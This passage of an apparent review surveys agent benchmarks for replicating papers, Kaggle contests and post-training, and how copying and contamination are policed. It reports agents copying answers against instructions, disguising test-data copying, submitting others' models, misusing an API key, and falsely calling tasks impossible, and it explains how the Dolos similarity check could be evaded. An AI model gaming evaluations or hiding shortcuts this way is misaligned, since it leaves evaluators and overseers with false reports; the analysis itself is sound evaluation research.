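The other experiment varied how much of the surrounding code agents could see. Agents that saw none of it passed 13.9% of tasks, and agents that saw all of it passed 36.1%. Agents shown only the passages most similar to the missing function passed 41.7%. These percentages fit a sample of just 36 tasks, in which the last two results differ by two tasks. That difference may be luck, but the larger gap between seeing some code and seeing none is less likely to be.

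A repository also gives the agent existing code to test its own code against. About 69% of first attempts crashed, and agents that could read the error and try again fixed some of them. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks when it followed a fixed sequence of steps without debugging, and 35.3% when it could choose its own actions. o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, improved less, from 27.8% to 33.3%. An agent writing everything itself can also debug, but it has to build a complete experiment before it gets its first useful error message.

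These results have limits. Five functions of average length come to about 130 lines, so even the hardest setting leaves most of the repository in place. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The original repositories are also public, and the agent's instructions do not forbid downloading them. Kim and colleagues did not see agents install packages, but they do not report searching the logs for copied code. A model may also have remembered a function from its training, which would look the same as inferring it from the surrounding code.

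### ReplicationBench and Kohler: data without code

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent none of the original code. The agent gets the manuscript, the data, details of the computing environment and the task instructions. Ye and colleagues divided 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, mostly with the help of a paper's own author. These authors submitted their source code so that Ye and colleagues could be sure the results were reproducible.

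The tasks vary widely in size. One of the easiest requires the agent to count the stars in a supplied catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. One of the hardest requires it to rebuild the force calculation of Abacus, a program that simulates how matter clusters in the universe, and measure its error. The instructions for the Abacus task give the method step by step, including the grid size. They supply some of what the agent would otherwise have learned from the code, so success on this task doesn't show that the published paper was enough to reproduce the result.

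Ye and colleagues left the original code out of the working folder, rather than forbidding its use and checking the logs afterwards. The agents had a command line and a Python interpreter but no web browser. The researchers also removed figures from the manuscript, along with any numbers that would give an answer away. When they put the numbers back, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying them, against their instructions and often after several failed attempts at the calculation.

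Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 22%. Its score rises to 39% when only its best attempts count, so it could do many tasks that it didn't do reliably. Agents had six hours, but the median run took 40 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5 minutes with o3 and 2 minutes with o4-mini. Agents often stopped after wrongly declaring a task impossible or too computationally demanding. Some replaced a difficult procedure with a simpler one, and only an expert would have noticed some of these errors.

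Ye and colleagues also tested for memorized answers by taking away the tools for running code and making the models guess. No model got more than 9% of the answers right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 5%. The low scores suggest that the models had memorized few of the results, but the test doesn't rule out memorized code. Remembering part of a public astronomy program may help a model a lot, but only when it has an interpreter.

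The social-science test by Kohler and colleagues also supplies the data without the original code and hides the published results. Ye and colleagues fill many of the gaps in the paper with detailed instructions, whereas Kohler and colleagues want to find out how much the gaps matter.

### PaperBenchX: the workflow has to run again

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Despite the similar name, it comes from a different company than OpenAI's PaperBench and uses different papers. Each task asks the agent to reproduce one important result with the field's specialist software. A chemistry task, for example, may require the agent to choose how finely a program should approximate the electrons in a molecule.

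The agent receives the paper, a specification of what to deliver, the software and an outline of the files to submit. Wu and colleagues hide a reference workflow, the results it produced and the grading criteria. Experts wrote this workflow for the benchmark, so hiding it is different from hiding the paper's original code. Finding the original code might help an agent and wouldn't break any published rule. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the agent can use the web while it works.

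After the agent submits its files, the PaperBenchX evaluator runs them again in a fresh environment, as in PaperBench. It also cuts off the network and gives points only for results from this second run. Typing the paper's published numbers into a file therefore earns no points, so the agent is allowed to see them, whereas Kim and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both remove them. If the agent claims that a simulation has settled on a stable answer, it must provide a log from the simulator as evidence. Copied code still passes, as it does in PaperBench.

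Even the best current models did poorly. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14% (full reproduction means earning more than 90% of the weighted points). Its average score with partial credit was 59.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind with 12 tasks and 58.2%, although Claude Opus 5 supplied the answers on the 12% of tasks that Fable 5.1 refused. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten models achieved full reproduction.

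Across all models, agents earned 63% of the points for building the model, 62% for running it and 43% for validation, which meant showing that the outcome supported the paper's claim. On one photonics task, GPT-6 Astra ran all the required simulations and got full marks for execution, but only 42% for validation because some of the physics was wrong. The original code might well have helped there, since it would contain the settings that the agent had to guess, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

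Wu and colleagues have published 12 of the tasks in a repository, with their grading criteria and reference results. Anyone who tests an agent on those tasks will need to block its access to the repository or check whether the agent visited it.

### Replica and Faraday: one figure in one hour

Falck and colleagues use replication for training as well as testing. Their collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. Each task removes one results figure from a paper. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to produce the figure from its own experiments. If the original experiment was too large, the agent is supposed to run the most faithful small version it can.

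Falck and colleagues give the agent the paper and some research libraries, but not the original code. They deliberately chose well-known papers, many of which have public implementations. Because the agent has internet access, withholding the code restricts the agent less than in ReplicationBench.

A language model judges each run using the agent's files and the full record of its actions. One of its five criteria is scientific integrity, which includes following the instructions and not cheating. The final score is the average of the five criteria, so a zero for integrity removes at most a fifth of the total marks unless the judge also lowers the other scores. This check works like a log audit, but the penalty is milder than in PaperBench, where a run with a confirmed violation loses all its marks.

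Some of the worst shortcuts that Falck and colleagues describe had little to do with copying. *Voyager*, one of the papers in their test, presents a program that learns skills in the game Minecraft, and the figure to be replicated shows whether those skills help with new tasks. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the skill library by hand and included the skills that solved the test. This defeats the experiment more thoroughly than running the original code would have, because the original program at least learns its skills.

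Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained on Replica, is a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. It decides what to investigate and whether the result is good enough, and it can hand programming work to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5. On *Voyager*, Faraday had its program learn the skills before testing them.

Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the scientific tasks, which it had not. On the scientific tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The same kind of judge supplied both these scores and the training signal, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge put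 it well ahead. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show what people would prefer on average.

Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect that this is because models' training data includes less about recent work and because recent experiments are harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, an agent that starts with no code still benefits from earlier research through its training data, especially when the paper is old and famous.

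### Which scores can be compared

| Test | Original code | What counts as success | Best result in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | supplied | all answers about the output are right | 95%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| AutoExperiment, one function missing | nearly all supplied | all results within 5% | 36.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| ReplicationBench | left out | all numbers in a task within the authors' tolerance | 22%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
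| PaperBenchX | left out | more than 90% of the points | 14%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Replica, scientific papers | left out | no pass mark, scores from 0 to 1 | Faraday ahead of two rivals on 60% of tasks |

Agents may do worse the less code they get, but we can't conclude this from the last column. CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench use papers from different fields, and the models and scaffolds also differ. Opus 4.5 gained 53 points on CORE-Bench from a better grader and scaffold, with the same amount of code, so a difference of that size between two benchmarks could easily be unrelated to how much code the agent receives.

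Differences in scoring rules can make a harder task produce higher scores. Agents in AutoExperiment passed almost nothing with five functions (130 lines) missing, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on PaperBench, where it had to write the whole repository. PaperBench gives credit for each part that works, whereas AutoExperiment gives none unless every result is right.

Using the same models doesn't solve the problem. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0 on PaperBench Code-Dev in its developer's own test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On PaperBenchX it averaged 46.8%, behind both. Code-Dev never runs the agent's code, while PaperBenchX grades only the results of running it. The two benchmarks also cover different subjects, and different people did the testing. It isn't possible to tell from these two figures how much of the gap comes from each difference.

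All of these benchmarks also choose papers that are expected to be reproducible. Kim and colleagues wanted repositories in good order and code that closely matched the paper, and Ye and colleagues needed authors who would cooperate. An agent in ordinary use will encounter worse papers and worse code, though not always together. A clear paper may come with a repository that no longer runs, and writing the code from scratch could then be quicker than repairing it.

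Comparisons within one benchmark are safer, such as CORE-Bench with and without the instructions for building the environment, or AutoExperiment with and without the surrounding code. To measure how much the original repository helps a current model, an evaluator would have to run that model on the same papers with all, some and none of the code, and score every run the same way. AutoExperiment comes closest to this, but it removes at most five functions.

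## MLE-bench: published Kaggle solutions are forbidden, libraries and public models are in use

In the replication tests, an agent tries to reproduce published results. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), built at OpenAI, instead gives agents 75 finished prediction contests from Kaggle. Its grading program scores only the accuracy of their predictions and does not examine the code, so a copied winning solution could earn a gold medal. Chan and colleagues therefore had to check for copying separately.

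### Contests and medals

In a typical Kaggle contest, the organisers publish training data with the answers and test data without them. Kaggle ranks competitors by how accurately they predict the missing answers. Many competitors later publish their code or describe what worked.

Chan and colleagues chose their 75 contests by hand from 586 candidates, with tasks ranging from predicting how mRNA vaccines break down to finding ink in ancient scrolls. They estimated that, excluding the time to train models, an experienced engineer could now write a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the contests, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15.

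Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. Chan and colleagues therefore usually make a new test set from part of the public training set, typically a tenth of the data. The agent receives the contest's description and data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU to submit a file of predictions. It can check whether the file has the right format, but not how accurate the predictions are.

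Chan and colleagues compare the agent's accuracy with the contest's final leaderboard and award medals by Kaggle's thresholds:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 more teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 more teams |

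The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. In a contest with 2,000 teams, for example, the agent has to match the team in 200th place.

The best agent in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle contests. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won them in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds.

### What agents may not do

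Chan and colleagues instruct the agent to train a model and use it to make predictions. The agent may not label the test data by hand. Without this rule, a language model could do well in some contests without any engineering. In a contest on detecting insults, for example, it could read each comment and label it directly. In others, it might remember the answers from its training data.

The agent also may not look at other people's solutions to the same contest, which are often on Kaggle or GitHub. Chan and colleagues warn in the instructions that plagiarised submissions will lose their score, but they don't forbid looking at solutions to other contests, even very similar ones. They also preinstalled Python packages for machine learning, so the agent doesn't have to write standard algorithms itself.

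When Chan and colleagues check the logs, they count it as a violation if the agent asked another language model for help through an outside service. The instructions don't mention this rule, so an agent could break it unknowingly. PaperBench's developers gave their agents a key for this kind of service, so an agent that learned to use one there could break the rule by doing the same in MLE-bench.

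### Pretrained models and internet access

Some benchmarks that ask agents to train models forbid pretrained weights. Chan and colleagues state no rule about them for MLE-bench, and whether an agent may use a pretrained model seems to depend on how it uses the model.

Fine-tuning a public model clearly counts as training one. Using a public model unchanged is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues require the predictions to come from a model separate from the agent, which a downloaded model is. But they also tell the agent to solve the task "by training a model", which an agent that only downloads one hasn't done. One of the 75 contests is about identifying dog breeds, and public image classifiers can already tell many apart. An agent could also download a language model and have it label the insulting comments. This would use no hand-labelling or outside service, but it would skip most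 of the engineering.

The rules on internet access are also unclear. Chan and colleagues ask other developers to report whether their agents had internet access and whether the prompts contained partial or complete Kaggle solutions, but they don't say whether their own agents had access. The documentation in the code repository, OpenAI's *MLE-Bench*, recommends a time limit and hardware but doesn't mention internet access or pretrained models. Two developers could therefore follow the recommendations while only one lets the agent search the web.

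Internet access is a bigger risk in MLE-bench than in PaperBench because most of the test answers are online. Chan and colleagues took these answers from Kaggle's public training data, and OpenAI publishes the scripts that split the data. An agent with access to Kaggle could download the original file and look up the answers.

Human competitors work under Kaggle's rules, which vary between contests. Chan and colleagues reprint the page of a 2019 contest on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. Competitors could use external data and pretrained models if they disclosed them to their rivals in a forum thread by 21 August, a week before the final deadline.

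Kaggle also generally lets competitors share code during a contest if they share it with everyone, so a beginner can start from a rival's public notebook (a document that combines code, output and comments). Competitors can reuse code from earlier contests too. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, mention a gold-medal notebook from Kaggle's second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest that reuses code from the winning solution to the first.

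| Resource | Human competitors | MLE-bench agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' code for the same contest | generally allowed if shared with everyone | forbidden |
| Winning code from an earlier contest | reused in at least one gold-medal notebook | not forbidden |
| Pretrained models and external data | allowed with disclosure in the 2019 contest | no stated rule |

MLE-bench is therefore stricter than Kaggle about rivals' code and vaguer about pretrained models. An agent working on the 2019 contest receives the original page with its disclosure rule but has no forum thread to post in. Chan and colleagues tell agents to follow the benchmark's instructions if they conflict with the contest's, but this doesn't help when the benchmark's instructions don't cover the matter. The UK AI Security Institute's version of MLE-bench in Inspect Evals requires users to accept each contest's rules on Kaggle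 before running it. Accepting them commits the person running the test but doesn't settle what the agent may download.

### A language model checks the logs

PaperBench's monitor searches for forbidden addresses. Chan and colleagues instead give a language model the agent's log and code, and ask it three questions:

1. Did the agent write the submission file by hand, without using a model to make the predictions?
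2. Did it call another language model through an outside service to help write code or make a submission?
3. Did it try to access contest data, code or other resources by unauthorised means?

In principle, this can catch an agent that opens a solution at an address nobody listed. Chan and colleagues ran the check on the medal-winning submissions and had people review everything the model flagged. Every flag was a false alarm. The model had flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's submissions and up to 6.7% of other agents' submissions for hand-written predictions. It had also flagged 11.8% of submissions from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for unauthorised access.

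The 14.1% means a fair amount of work for the reviewers. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each contest, for a total of 1,200 runs and about 200 medals, so the checker must have raised nearly 30 false alarms for this one agent.

The review shows that the checker is overcautious, but not how many violations it missed. Measuring that would require running it on logs with known violations, and Chan and colleagues report no such test. They also left out runs that won no medal. This doesn't affect the main score, since those runs add nothing to it, but it means the results can't show how often agents tried to cheat.

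### Dolos compares the code

In their second check, Chan and colleagues look directly for copied code, which PaperBench's developers didn't do. They use Dolos, a free tool for finding plagiarism in students' programming assignments, to compare the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the same contest.

Dolos converts each file into tokens, which represent the kinds of symbols in the code. All variable names become the same kind of token, so an agent can't hide copying by renaming variables. Dolos then takes fingerprints from runs of 23 consecutive tokens and calculates what fraction of fingerprints the two files share. If the similarity is above 60%, Chan and colleagues disqualify the attempt and have a person review it.

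A simplified example with runs of three tokens shows how this works. Suppose that a public notebook contains the first line in this table, and that an agent submits one of the other two:

| Line of code | Runs of three tokens | Similarity to the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| `price = area * 2 + tax` | `name = name`, `= name *`, `name * number`, `* number +`, `number + name` | (original) |
| `cost = size * 2 + fee` | the same five | 5 of 5, or 100% |
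| `cost = fee + size * 2` | `name = name`, `= name +`, `name + name`, `+ name *`, `name * number` | 2 of 5, or 40% |

The agent has renamed everything in the second line, and Dolos still finds a perfect match. In the third line, the agent has also swapped the two parts of the sum. This doesn't change the result of the calculation, but it lowers the similarity to 40%, which is too low to trigger a review.

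With runs of 23 tokens, two programs are much less likely to match by accident, but a single change can break as many as 23 runs. A program of 1,000 tokens has 978 runs, so an agent that changed 18 well-spaced tokens would break 414 of them and reduce the similarity to about 58%. The changes would have to alter the kind of token without breaking the program, but a language model could do this easily. An agent could also keep the similarity low by copying only the most valuable third of a notebook, without disguising it, and writing the rest itself.

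Chan and colleagues found no medal-winning submission with more than 60% similarity to any of the 50 notebooks. This is good evidence that the agents didn't submit one of those notebooks nearly unchanged, but weak evidence that they took nothing from published solutions.

Dolos can't detect a borrowed strategy. For example, in a contest to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels would produce and use, it helps to predict production per unit of installed capacity and then multiply by the capacity. If a competitor explained this idea on a forum, an agent could read the post and write its own code, which need not resemble the competitor's any more than independent work would. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect.

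### Did GPT-4o remember the solutions?

Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for contamination in two ways.

In the first test, they measured how familiar the model was with each contest. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it has seen in training. Chan and colleagues define familiarity with a document of n tokens as the average probability of its actual tokens, each given the ones before it:

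familiarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

MLE-bench averaged its measure of GPT-4o's familiarity with a contest over the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by winners explaining their approach. It found no correlation between GPT-4o's familiarity with a contest and its score there.

This measure is rough because it also depends on what a post contains. A model can easily predict ordinary phrases in a post it has never seen, and it has trouble predicting unusual code even in one it has. Contests also differ in difficulty, which could hide a modest benefit from memorization.

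For the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise. They removed the contests' names, references to Kaggle and anything else the agent didn't strictly need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones.

At least one rewritten description, that of the 2019 chemistry contest, still contains the original file names, column names and example row numbers, so a model that knew the contest could have recognised it. The results also have standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so a real drop of two points could have gone unnoticed. That would be almost a quarter of the medals for an agent with a medal rate of 8.5%. Still, the tests make it unlikely that GPT-4o won most of its medals by recognising contests from their descriptions and repeating memorized solutions.

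Other models showed some signs of memorization. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could continue the data file of Kaggle's well-known *Titanic* contest for several rows. Chan and colleagues gave up on testing Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google's service kept blocking its output as recitation. The model may have been repeating Kaggle code, or the service may have blocked it just because a lot of machine-learning code looks alike.

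The reassuring results cover only GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues explicitly make no guarantee about future models. As with PaperBench's repositories, developers have since had more time to collect the solutions as training data. A newer model may also make better use of the solutions it remembers. GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid submission, so remembering that the winner combined five neural networks wouldn't have helped it much. A model that can build and debug those networks in a few hours would benefit more.

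*Position* (2025), a paper that recommends live competitions for testing AI systems, proposes a much stricter standard, under which a test counts as leaked once anyone has shared its data online or sent it to a model. MLE-bench failed this standard before its release because its test data came from public files. This doesn't show that any particular model memorized the data, but it makes memorization very hard to rule out.

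### Old contests and new tools

Chan and colleagues caution that agents, even without cheating, can often use newer technology than the original competitors had. Two of the 75 contests date from 2013 and involve recognising the calls of whales and birds. An agent can now download a neural network trained on huge collections of sound or images, but it competes for a medal against teams that had no such networks.

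Jin and colleagues publish an example in which a public model supplies most of the ability to process language in an agent's program. The task, from a 2025 contest, is to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule. The program loads e5-large-v2, a public model that converts text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program uses these numbers to measure how close each comment is to the rule and to examples that break or follow it. It also counts web links, then trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on all these measurements.

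The human competitors in this contest could also have used such a model, so the comparison with them is fair. In a contest from 2013, the same approach would give the agent a large advantage. Its medal would show that it can solve the problem well with today's tools, but not that it would have beaten the original teams with the tools available in 2013.

The 2024 agents won medals mainly in older contests, from 2013 to 2022, and rarely in later ones. Newer tools could explain this pattern, but so could memorized solutions, since people have had longer to write about the older contests. Chan and colleagues add that the recent contests are often more challenging.

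### Scores in 2026 and help from the web

OpenAI's leaderboard shows how quickly scores rose. These are some of its entries up to February 2026:

| System | Main model | Date | Attempts with a medal | Developers report using leaked test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | four models from three companies | February 2026 | 77.8% | yes |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | February 2026 | 62.7% | yes |
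| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 61.3% | no |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | 61.3% | no |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | December 2025 | 56.4% | no |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 44.0% | no |
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 17.1% | no |

The last column relies on what developers volunteer, so a "no" may not have been verified. OpenAI lists four contests in which the supplied files reveal some or all of the answers. In one, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include a field for the giver's username that reveals the outcome. An agent can use that field without copying anyone's code, and Dolos and the three log questions might not detect it. These four contests can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, much less than Disarray's lead over the systems without a reported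 leak. OpenAI has postponed repairs until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing entries.

The entries also differ in how long the agents ran. PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24, while MLEvolve reached 61.3% in 12. Some of the rise since 2024 surely comes from better models, but the leaderboard doesn't separate their effect from that of longer runs, better scaffolds and outside help.

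Agents now commonly use outside knowledge. Jin and colleagues report that two systems, MLE-STAR and MARS, search the web during a task for the best available models and for winning solutions to similar contests. MLEvolve uses a knowledge base that its developers prepared in advance. MLE-bench's rules allow an agent to learn from other contests but forbid it to view winners' explanations of the contest it is working on, which a web search can also return. Jin and colleagues found no report that MLE-STAR or MARS restrict their searches to prevent this, but they don't show that either system read a forbidden solution.

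Blocking a contest by name isn't enough, because Kaggle often runs a series of similar contests. For example, a filter for the name of the first AI Mathematical Olympiad contest would still let an agent read the gold-medal notebook from the second contest, and that notebook contains some of the first winner's code. According to Jin and colleagues, the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly because of such fairness concerns. It therefore has no scores for the last several generations of models.

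### How much a borrowed strategy can help

Jin and colleagues also measured what agents gain from other people's strategies when the agents can't look up the answer. They collected 160 Kaggle contests and set 12 aside as tests. From the other 148, an AI system extracted short written lessons, such as when to split the data by date or how to treat information that arrives late. They excluded the test contests' solutions, as well as later contests that might have borrowed from them. The tested agents had no web search.

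They scored each contest on a scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. Without the lessons, an agent using a small DeepSeek model averaged 0.302. With them it averaged 0.676, and it improved on all 12 contests, though for one of them the improvement could have been chance. (The scale depends on the runs themselves, so this doesn't mean that the predictions became twice as accurate.)

In the solar-panel contest, the average error fell from 228 to 65. In one run without the lessons, the agent assumed it would have up-to-date figures, but the contest supplies them two days late. Its program did well on the agent's own trial data and then failed on the real test. One of the lessons warned about this kind of delay, although it came from related contests that had nothing to do with energy.

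These lessons came from other contests, so MLE-bench's rules would allow them. Winners' explanations of the test contests themselves would probably have helped even more, and Dolos wouldn't have detected their use.

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two contests with GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model from OpenAI. In a 2025 contest to match photographs of the same scene, the model scored 42.8 without the lessons, just short of the 43.34 needed for a gold medal, and 52.0 with them. In a contest to predict how many likes YouTube videos would get, it didn't reach the median human score with or without the lessons.

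## RE-Bench and small training tasks: when a ready-made model may replace training

MLE-bench has no stated rule on pretrained models. This gap matters more when the agent's whole task is to train a model, because a freely available model may already perform better than any the agent could train in the time allowed.

### A trained model and a downloaded one

In a hypothetical benchmark task, each agent must submit a small language model that sorts a company's customer emails into twenty categories. The agent gets 10 hours on one GPU and a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The score is the share of unseen emails that the submitted model sorts correctly. The base model scores 30%.

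| Agent | What it does | Score | Points added by its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trains the base model for 10 hours | 62% | 32 |
| B | downloads a version that the base model's developer has already trained to follow instructions | 81% | 0 |
| C | downloads the same version and trains it further on the company's old emails | 86% | 5 |

Agent A's score measures what it can do with the budget, such as finding data, choosing a training method and fixing crashes. Agent B's score mostly measures the model developer's work, which may have taken thousands of GPU hours, so the 10-hour limit no longer restricts most of the work being scored. B deserves some credit for finding a good model, but that is a different skill from training one. C's score reflects both its own work and the developer's, and someone who sees only the 86% can't tell how much C added.

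Ranking the agents by the last column wouldn't solve this, since going from 81% to 86% may be harder than going from 30% to 62%. It is simpler to make every agent start from the same model. Somebody else trained that model too, but all the agents have it, so it can't explain a difference between them.

If the company only needs its emails sorted, B's model is better than A's and costs almost nothing, and C's is better still. The company should check the licence and test the model on its own recent emails, but an agent that trained a worse model itself would be wasting money. Training from the base model makes sense if the company needs to know exactly what data went into the later training, or if it wants to try a training method that it will use again elsewhere.

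### PostTrainBench: the same base model for everyone

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives real agents a task much like agent A's. The task is post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. An agent has 10 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU to improve one of four small base models on one of seven tests. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, medical advice, creative writing and function calling, in which a model must write a correct command for another program. The agent has unrestricted internet access but no starter code or training data.

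The instructions require the agent to submit a model that it trained itself from the base model it was given. It may not fine-tune any other model, download an instruction-tuned version of the base model, train on the test's questions or answers, or change the evaluation script.

After each run, another agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code and decides whether the run broke the rules on models or test data. If it did, the run gets the untrained base model's score. This penalty is milder than PaperBench's zero, but in both cases readers can't tell from an average whether runs cheated or their training achieved nothing. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, for example, has this problem because it charts the average from the public leaderboard and adds only the scaffold's name.

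The judge's instructions are looser than the agent's. They allow an agent to download other models to look at or run, as long as it doesn't fine-tune them, study their internals or submit them. An agent that downloads the official instruction-tuned version just to see how well it does therefore breaks its instructions but should pass the check.

An agent that can run another model can also train on its answers, which is called distillation. This gives the submission some of the other model's ability without any of its weights. Rank and colleagues don't seem to regard this as cheating in itself, since they expect that agents will probably need distillation or other advanced methods to catch up with the official models. But some tests need a key for OpenAI's paid models, and agents may use it only for evaluation, not to generate training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this restriction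 about two and a half hours into one run. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

### What the download would be worth

| Model | Weighted average over the seven tests |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
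| Best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% |

Without any training, an agent that ignored the rule and submitted the official model every time would score more than twice as much as the best agent. Each substitution would add about 1.6 points on average, because the 43.6-point gap between the base and official models is spread over 28 pairs of model and test.

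The average gives more weight to tests on which the official models improved less:

weight of a test = 1 / (official models' score − base models' score)

Rank and colleagues then scale the weights to add up to 1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the official models score 29.2% and the base models 1.7%. On BFCL, a function-calling test, the scores are 85.0% and 1.5%. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

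The 7.5% makes the agents' training look more effective than it was. Base models often lose points because they answer in the wrong format, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they do worse than random guessing. Showing them a few examples raises the average by 10.6 points without any training. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach around 30% fairly easily by teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers. The more recent *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a similar score, 32.86%, for GLM-5.2 running in Meta-Train, a framework that repeatedly proposes a training plan, carries it out and evaluates the result.

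A model trained by an agent can outscore the official instruction-tuned version on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scores 67%. An agent-trained SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, against 84% for the official version. The agents trained for this one test, whereas the official models have to be good at many things. A user who needed only function calling might therefore prefer the agent's Gemma model, but Google's would almost certainly be preferred as a general assistant.

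The 89% needs some caution, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data in other runs. The dataset's "train" section contains the evaluation questions, and the agent often failed to notice. Runs that the judge flags get the base model's score, so the 89% run presumably wasn't flagged, but Rank and colleagues warn that the judge can wrongly flag or wrongly clear a run.

### How often agents submitted someone else's model

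Rank and colleagues report one case in their main results. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, repeatedly failed to fine-tune the smaller of the two Qwen base models, then submitted the official instruction-tuned version with a comment in its script that its own attempts had "produced garbage output". Kimi had one run on each of the 28 pairs, so its rate was 1 in 28. Rank and colleagues don't say how many runs their audit of the newer agents covered, so an overall rate can't be calculated.

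In an earlier version of the benchmark with simpler instructions, Claude also downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues responded by rewriting the instructions and adding the judge. In another run, Claude considered using Qwen3-1.7B, which it knew was good at function calling, then reread its instructions and noticed that they required Qwen3-1.7B-Base. An agent could confuse such similar names by accident, but Kimi's comment shows that it knew which model it was submitting.

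Kimi's decision would have been sensible in ordinary work. A user whose training runs had all failed would probably be glad to have a working model and an honest note about where it came from. In PostTrainBench it makes the score invalid, because the score would have reflected the official developer's training rather than Kimi's.

Training on test data was far more common. The judge flagged it 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 of these flags in 84 runs. Some cases could have been accidents, such as using a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test, but others could not have been. In one, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

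The judge reads code, so it can detect a substitution only if the agent left a trace of it there. The submitted weights would provide better evidence. An unchanged copy of an official model matches the public file exactly. If the agent had trained the copy a little further, its weights would differ from the official model's but would usually still be much closer to them than to the base model's. Rank and colleagues report no such comparison.

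### 1GC-7RC: no pretrained weights, with one exception

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) also removes the base model. Its seven tasks include predicting the next character in Shakespeare, classifying small images, sorting news articles and forecasting the temperature of electricity transformers. The agent starts with a simple, working training script and has between 40 and 120 minutes on one GPU to improve on it.

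Agents must train their models from scratch. They may not use the internet, download data, code or weights, install packages, or leave the task's folder. They can still use libraries already installed on the machine. On a task about forest types, for example, GPT-5.5 combined a neural network with two older kinds of classifier and got the best average accuracy, 97.2%.

Kampa and colleagues want to test what an agent knows about designing and training models, not how well it uses models that others have trained. But the ban on pretrained models makes the tasks less realistic. Someone sorting news articles at work would probably start with a pretrained language model, so a score on that task doesn't show how well the agent would do the job with normal tools.

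The exception is semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a photograph as part of something, such as a dog, a car or the background. Kampa and colleagues considered it infeasible to train a competitive model from scratch in 80 minutes on only 1,464 images. They therefore supply two versions of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, and let the agent use either, both or neither. The agent still has to design and train the part that turns DINOv3's output into labels.

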